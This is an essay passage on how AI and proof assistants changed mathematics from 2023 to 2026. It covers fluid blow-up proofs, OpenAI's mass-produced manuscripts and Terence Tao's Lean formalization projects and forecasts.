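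Gómez-Serrano's team, which included Tristan Buckmaster, represented the unknown profile by a neural network. They put the network's output into the equations, measured the difference between the two sides, and adjusted the network to reduce it. The method needs no examples of correct solutions. According to the National Academies, it produced a profile for the Euler equations, and Gómez-Serrano said it could find solutions that nobody had managed to compute by traditional methods.

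An approximate profile does not prove blow-up, because the true equations might have no exact solution near it. The team next aimed to prove blow-up for both sets of equations without the cylinder wall. Gómez-Serrano expected that combining machine learning with computer-assisted proof would achieve this.

Three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows blow-up in a fluid under a smooth outside force, and the official statement of the problem allows such a force. On 20 November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they did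 the same for the Euler equations. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier–Stokes singularity* (November 2026) covers both results, which have computer-checkable versions.

Credit for the September result is in dispute. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Gómez-Serrano was right that AI and computer-checked proof would combine to settle these questions, but the AI was of a different kind. The network in the 2023 talk was a tool for solving one set of equations numerically, whereas language models did much of the work in 2026. Agents can also write and run numerical code, so the results alone do not show how much the search for profiles contributed.

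### Kontorovich's conjectures

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University made two conjectures about AI. The first was that language models trained only on natural language would not reason reliably about mathematics at a professional level. He argued that nearly everyone learns to speak without instruction, but advanced mathematics takes years of training. The first conjecture was a common view at the workshop. Wagner and Yann LeCun said that language models could not reason on their own.

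Kontorovich also asked researchers at Google and OpenAI who hoped to prove the conjecture wrong how anyone would certify a professional-level proof in prose if a model produced one. The second conjecture, a response to that problem, was that progress would come from a loop in which a model suggests steps and a proof assistant accepts or rejects them. The loop would need far more formal mathematics to train on than existed, and more than people could ever write by hand, so Kontorovich urged work on autoformalization.

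The clearest evidence against the first conjecture comes from models that answered in prose. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that a straightforward query to a chatbot settled the "unit distance" conjecture in geometry, which had been open for 80 years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model, and Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt.

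Read literally, the first conjecture is still untested, because companies also train their models on code and by reinforcement learning, and none of these results shows what natural language alone can do. The expectation behind it, that a language model would need something quite different added before it could do professional mathematics, has mostly proved wrong. Reliability is harder to judge. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, but these were open problems, and failing to solve one is not the same as reasoning badly. False proofs are better evidence of unreliability. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error.

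Proof assistants catch that kind of slip, which supports Kontorovich's point about certification. Yet most of the manuscripts had no formal proof. Two days after the release, *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) counted 162 of the 722 (22%) as verified in Lean. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) puts the share with Lean code at about 45%. OpenAI may have added code between the two counts, or the counts may use different criteria. Either way, a model can produce research-level proofs in bulk without formalizing each one.

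The second conjecture is well supported as an account of how to trust a proof, but less well supported as an account of how AI would learn to find one. Even a complete Lean file shows only that a proof is correct, not whether Lean was used to search for it or to train the model.

Kontorovich also imagined AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof might be completely incomprehensible, or clear and beautiful. He presented this as a distant possibility and turned at once to the more modest prediction that AI would assist mathematicians. A proof found with AI came in November 2026, less than three and a half years after the talk.

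On 26 November, Brumfiel reported for NPR on an AI proof of a century-old hypothesis and asked whether anyone would ever understand it (*The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, 2026). Two days later, mathematicians were still working through the proof (Brumfiel, *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?*, 2026), and it is too early to tell which kind of proof it is.

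## What Tao wrote and tried in 2023

The proceedings of the June workshop contain little of Tao's own opinion, but he gave it elsewhere that year. He ran a workshop of his own, lectured on the subject and published an essay with a forecast for a specific date. In the autumn he learned Lean and used it on two of his papers.

### Talks and an essay

Tao's interest in computer-checked mathematics predates ChatGPT. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes a November 2014 panel at which Tao predicted that hundreds of mathematicians might one day work on a single project and that software might check the result. The other panellists thought this preposterous. Tao had already seen this kind of collaboration on a smaller scale in the Polymath Project, which Timothy Gowers started in 2009 and which let anyone help solve a problem in the comments on a blog. Polymath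 produced theorems, but a moderator had to check every contribution by hand, which limited the size of its projects.

In July 2022 Tao began to organize a workshop on how computers were helping mathematical research. His co-organizers included Kevin Buzzard, then the best-known advocate of formal mathematics. The workshop ran from 13 to 17 February 2023 at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles. According to IPAM's *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2023), the goal was to bring mathematicians and computer scientists together to explore what proof assistants, automated reasoning, computer algebra and machine learning could do for pure mathematics. Tao had thought Lean would take months to learn, but Buzzard persuaded him to try it, and Tao also felt he should use what he was promoting.

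On 13 April, Tao spoke at the fortieth anniversary of SLMath, the mathematics institute in Berkeley. His abstract, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (Tao, 2023), added generative AI to the list of modern tools. SLMath's *The Promise of Computer-Assisted Mathematics* (2023) summarizes the themes, starting with the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to 1,834 cases, which computers and Haken's daughter checked. In the 1990s another team cut the number to 633, few enough for computers to do all the checking, and in 2005 Benjamin Werner and Georges Gonthier verified the whole proof in the proof assistant Coq. SLMath adds that many mathematicians find such a proof sound but unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The summary doesn't separate the institute's reflections from Tao's, so it is weak evidence that he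 shared this view in 2023.

The essay, *Embracing change and resetting expectations* (Tao, 2023), is much better evidence because Tao wrote it himself. Microsoft published it on 12 June, the day the National Academies workshop opened, in a collection whose contributors were not paid. Tao argued that people would have to unlearn what decades of software had taught them. A conventional program needs carefully formatted input and gives reliable output. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, handled vague requests and messy text well, but its answers could be nonsense. Tao had pasted in the first pages of a recent preprint and got back half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk. At first he worded his prompts as precisely as computer code, but he got the best results when he stopped doing so and gave the model a lot of raw text.

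GPT-4's mathematics was harder to judge. Tao can usually tell from an argument's style that it is hopeless, but with GPT-4 he couldn't, and he had to read line by line. Even its nonsense often included relevant concepts, though, and an expert could sometimes turn it into a correct and original argument. He then predicted that the AI of 2026 would be a "trustworthy co-author" for mathematicians who used it properly, and he expected the same in many other fields.

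Tao's prediction applied to AI "when used properly" and combined with proof checkers, internet search and software for symbolic algebra, not to a chatbot's unaided answers. He also asked how journals would cope once a graduate student guided by AI could produce an entry-level paper in less than a day, and wrote that mathematicians were largely unprepared for such questions.

He also joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2021, and by 2024 he was co-chair of its working group on generative AI.

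### Learning Lean

On 9 October Tao announced that he would finally get to know Lean, with help from AI where necessary. He chose a short paper of his own (ten pages by Hartnett's count, twelve by Tao's) that answered a question about Maclaurin's inequality from an online forum.

The inequality is about averages of products. For a list of numbers, the mean sₖ is the average of all products of k of them. For 1, 2 and 3, s₁ is 2, s₂ is (2 + 3 + 6)/3 = 11/3, and s₃ is 6. Maclaurin's inequality states that the k-th root of sₖ never increases as k grows, and here the roots are 2, 1.91 and 1.82. This can fail when some of the numbers are negative. For 1, 1, −1 and −1, s₁ is 0 but s₄ is 1. Tao (2023), in *A Maclaurin type inequality*, proved a substitute that allows negative numbers by using two neighbouring means. For k smaller than l,

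|sₗ|^(1/l) ≤ C · √(l/k) · max(|sₖ|^(1/k), |sₖ₊₁|^(1/(k+1)))

where C is a constant that does not depend on the numbers.

Tao thought the formalization might take a week. The hard parts of the proof went into Lean easily, and the trivial parts held him up. In the paper he could take it for granted that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. In Lean he had to search mathlib for a lemma that would justify the step. He also had to state what kind of number he meant by 3, because Lean treats the natural number 3, the integer 3 and the real number 3 as different objects. The distinction can change an answer, and Lean accepts both of these lines:

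```
example : (3 : ℕ) / 2 = 1 := by norm_num
example : (3 : ℝ) / 2 = 1.5 := by norm_num
```

The first line is about natural numbers, where division discards the remainder, and the second is about real numbers. Anyone who works with an expression like |sₖ|^(1/k) in Lean has to be careful about this difference, which nobody would think about on paper. Here k is a natural number, and if Lean treats 1/k as a natural number too, the exponent is 0 whenever k is 2 or more.

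Tao (2023) found another of these "obvious" facts surprisingly challenging to prove in Lean, namely that a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. In late October, each line of one section was taking him about an hour (Tao, 2023). He knew the syntax by then, but Lean's tools for routine algebra slowed him down because they lagged behind those in ordinary computer algebra packages.

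The work turned up a mistake in the paper. On 24 October Tao (2023) reported that the expression ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)) is undefined when n = 3 and k = 2, because the denominator is then zero. The argument still held for n ≥ 8, and he could treat smaller cases separately, with a worse constant.

Tao announced on 6 November that he had finished. In a summary on Mastodon, he estimated that the work had taken about a hundred hours over a month, some twenty times as long as writing the paper. The Lean code was only about three times as long as the original text, so most of the extra time had gone on finding out what to type. He also got an explicit value for C from Lean, 160e⁷, or about 175,000. GPT had helped him learn the syntax much faster, and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, could often complete a line or more. But he could learn many tricks only from people on the Lean forum,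 some of whom wrote new tools for him, including one that converts inequalities between natural numbers into inequalities between real numbers.

Formal writing was better than prose for revising a long argument. If Tao changed an assumption at the start, Lean immediately showed him which later steps no longer worked, whereas dozens of small edits to a prose proof tend to introduce new errors. Tao asked himself whether he would formalize another paper soon and answered, "Probably not as a solo project".

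### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture

A week later he started a group project. On 9 November Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had posted a proof of a conjecture about sets and their sums. Mathematicians name the conjecture after Gregory Freiman and Imre Ruzsa, although Ruzsa told Quanta Magazine (2023) that Katalin Marton had probably thought of it first.

The theorem is about strings of n zeros and ones, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. For a set A of such strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A, including a member added to itself. A subgroup is a set of strings whose sums all stay in the set, and adding one fixed string to every member of a subgroup gives a coset. *On a conjecture of Marton* (Gowers, Green and colleagues, 2023) proves that if A + A has at most K times as many members as A, then at most 2K¹² cosets of some subgroup no larger than A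 are enough to cover A.

The five strings 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011 and 0100 have eight different sums, which are the strings that begin with 0, so K is 8/5 = 1.6. The four strings that begin with 00 form a subgroup, and the fifth lies in the coset of strings that begin with 01, so two cosets cover the set. The five strings 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 have less structure. They have eleven different sums, so K is 11/5 = 2.2.

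The theorem is trivially true for sets this small, because the limit for K = 1.6 is 562 cosets and there are only sixteen strings of length four. It is useful for huge sets because the limit depends only on K, not on the size of A. Ruzsa's original bound was 2K² times 2 to the power K⁴. For K = 3, that is about 4 × 10²⁵ cosets, compared with about a million for 2K¹².

The proof works with random strings instead of sets. The entropy H of a random string measures how uncertain its value is, and the four mathematicians define the distance between random strings X and Y as

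d(X, Y) = H(X′ + Y′) − ½H(X′) − ½H(Y′)

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. If X and Y are both random members of one subgroup, their sum is just another random member of it, and the distance is 0. The proof then has three steps:

1. Start from two random strings X₀ and Y₀, and choose the pair X, Y that makes the score d(X, Y) + (d(X₀, X) + d(Y₀, Y))/9 as small as possible.
2. Show that whenever d(X, Y) is above 0, some other pair has a lower score. This is the hard part. It follows that the best pair has d(X, Y) = 0, which can happen only if there is a subgroup at distance 0 from both.
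3. Compare the best score with that of the pair X = Y₀, Y = X₀, which is 11/9 of d(X₀, Y₀). Multiplying by 9 shows that the distances from X₀ and Y₀ to the subgroup add up to at most 11 times d(X₀, Y₀).

A further argument turns this into the statement about sets.

In *Welcome!*, posted on the Lean forum on 13 November, Tao (2023) invited volunteers to formalize the paper. He was already confident that the proof was correct, and wanted to learn how formalization works, especially when many people take part. He expected the appendix on entropy to be the hardest part.

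Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student, had a rough blueprint ready within a day or so, with the proof divided into thirteen sections. Tao split the sections into lemmas with proofs of about five lines, compared with about twenty in an ordinary paper. On 22 November he posted a list of 22 open lemmas for volunteers to claim. Six days later he had more volunteers than work, and when he offered one extra task, Kim Morrison finished it in 46 minutes.

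Lean accepted the whole proof on 5 December, 22 days after the invitation and eight weeks after Tao began learning the language. In his closing message, *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) thanked nineteen people by name, including Heather Macbeth from the workshop's planning committee. He later said there were about twenty collaborators. According to the online magazine Plus, there were about thirty, some of them computer scientists or people who simply liked puzzles.

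Tao estimated that he had written only 5% of the code. He had spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating people. This encouraged him because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert Lean programmers. He was right about the appendix. Rémy Degenne, who contributed more than 5,000 lines, said they all concerned basic facts about entropy, not the main argument. The project found only very minor typos in the paper.

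### Commelin's objections

Eight minutes after Tao's message, Johan Commelin, who had helped lead the Liquid Tensor Experiment, questioned its encouraging conclusion. Commelin wrote that Tao had received so much help because a team of star mathematicians had just settled an open conjecture. He added that it was unclear how the mathematical community would credit people who formalize proofs, or whether the work would count on the job market. Speakers on Tao's June panel had made the same complaint about careers.

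Tao called the point about credit a good one. He offered to mention contributions in letters of reference and said that he and his co-authors would cite the Lean project in their paper. He wasn't sure about naming contributors there, because someone would have to decide how large a contribution had to be to merit a mention. He thought a planned journal for formalization would help, but he was wary of numerical scores because people can game them. In the revised paper, Gowers and colleagues name Dillies as joint founder of the project and thank the other participants through a link to a list, which a hiring committee would have to open to see their names.

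Others agreed with Commelin about fame. Patrick Massot, who created the blueprint software, said that someone like Scholze or Tao could get fifteen people working at once, and that this did not work without such a person. A project on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished the same week, had not attracted a similar rush of volunteers and had gone much more slowly. Massot also pointed out that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online in the three weeks the volunteers took to formalize one.

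The subject also helped. Buzzard observed that a new paper in combinatorics may rest on little earlier theory, while one in number theory can depend on thousands of pages. The amount of background a proof needs matters more than its length. The Liquid Tensor Experiment took about eighteen months to formalize a ten-page proof because Lean lacked so much of the background, while the 33-page Freiman–Ruzsa proof took three weeks.

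Tao's trial showed that a mathematician new to Lean could lead the formalization of a major result before its authors had submitted it to a journal, which nobody could have been sure of in June. The trial doesn't show how much effort the same work would take an unknown mathematician, who would have to find the volunteers first. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed, since nobody repeated the work without it. Massot still wrote of AI as something that might help at some point.

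Later phases of the project suggest that work slows when the excitement fades. Tao had warned in December 2023 against expecting another "speed run". Eleven months later, he had to restart work on two extensions, with about 46 pieces still to fill in (Tao, 2024, *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0*). By May 2025, volunteers had verified a proof that lowers the constant from 11 to 9, but the extension to other groups was only about half done (Tao, 2025, *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0*). Tao was as famous as before, so the prestige of a newly solved conjecture probably explains part of the original rush.

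### The forecast and Tao's later judgments

In *Machine assisted proof*, which he finished in June 2024, Tao discussed proof assistants, machine learning and language models together. He was most interested in combining tools so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, a language model could do the tedious parts of formalization while a proof assistant checks its output for errors. People can check machine learning results in a similar way. In the 2021 work on knots, researchers found that only three of about two dozen geometric measurements mattered much for predicting a knot property called the signature. Further computation disproved their first guess at a formula, and they proved a modified one.

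Tao estimated that a formal proof was still about twenty times as hard to write as an informal one, the same ratio as in his own trial. He saw no fundamental obstacle to bringing that ratio below one, which would make a proof easier to write in Lean than in prose. His forecast for AI was more cautious than the essay of the year before. He expected valuable AI assistants in the near future and dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI that solves complex problems on its own as science fiction.

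Later in 2024 Tao started the Equational Theories Project, in which people and software worked out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others. The project covered about 22 million such questions, and Lean checked the answers.

His opinion of language models was still mixed that September, when he compared working with a new OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he was much more positive. *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that he told a conference at IPAM that AI was "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it "saves more time than it wastes". He used it to search the literature, write code, draw figures and test whether an idea was worth pursuing, and because he now lost little when an attempt failed, he could try "crazier things". Nicholson was writing for OpenAI, which has an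 interest in such praise. But the article also reports that Tao found the models useful as assistants and not as peers, with few deep ideas of their own, which OpenAI would have little reason to invent.

In July 2026 Tao addressed the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia and asked the audience to think about what they wanted from mathematics. His August essay on "proof abundance" is the written version of the talk. It divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the textbooks. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one where AI can help least. Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him on proofs of 100,000 lines that "no one understands", perhaps not even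 the people who prompted the AI.

In 2023 Tao's complaint about AI's style was that he could not tell from the writing whether an argument was wrong, but in 2026 he worried that even a correct proof could be too smooth to learn from. A human author tends to slow down, apologize or add an unusually careful lemma where the work was hard, which shows the reader where to concentrate. Tao displayed a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he had covered in frustrated notes when he was young, and said that struggling through such papers had taught him how Bourgain thought.

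Tao's 2023 forecast of AI's ability was right about the date but underestimated the scale. Within months of the address, AI systems had found proofs of some of the most famous open problems, which is more than most human co-authors could offer. The 2024 article was less accurate, because little more than two years later AI agents did what Tao had called science fiction. The word "trustworthy" is accurate under the conditions he set, which included a proof checker, but an unchecked proof in prose still needs a careful reader.

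Tao would no longer accept the word "co-author" literally. He endorses the Leiden Declaration's rule that credit and responsibility belong to people. He adds his own rule that nobody should publish a result, even one verified by a proof assistant, if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. At the end of the written address, he thanks five mathematicians for their comments and separately discloses that he used AI to search the literature, make diagrams, complete text and turn his slides into a paper.
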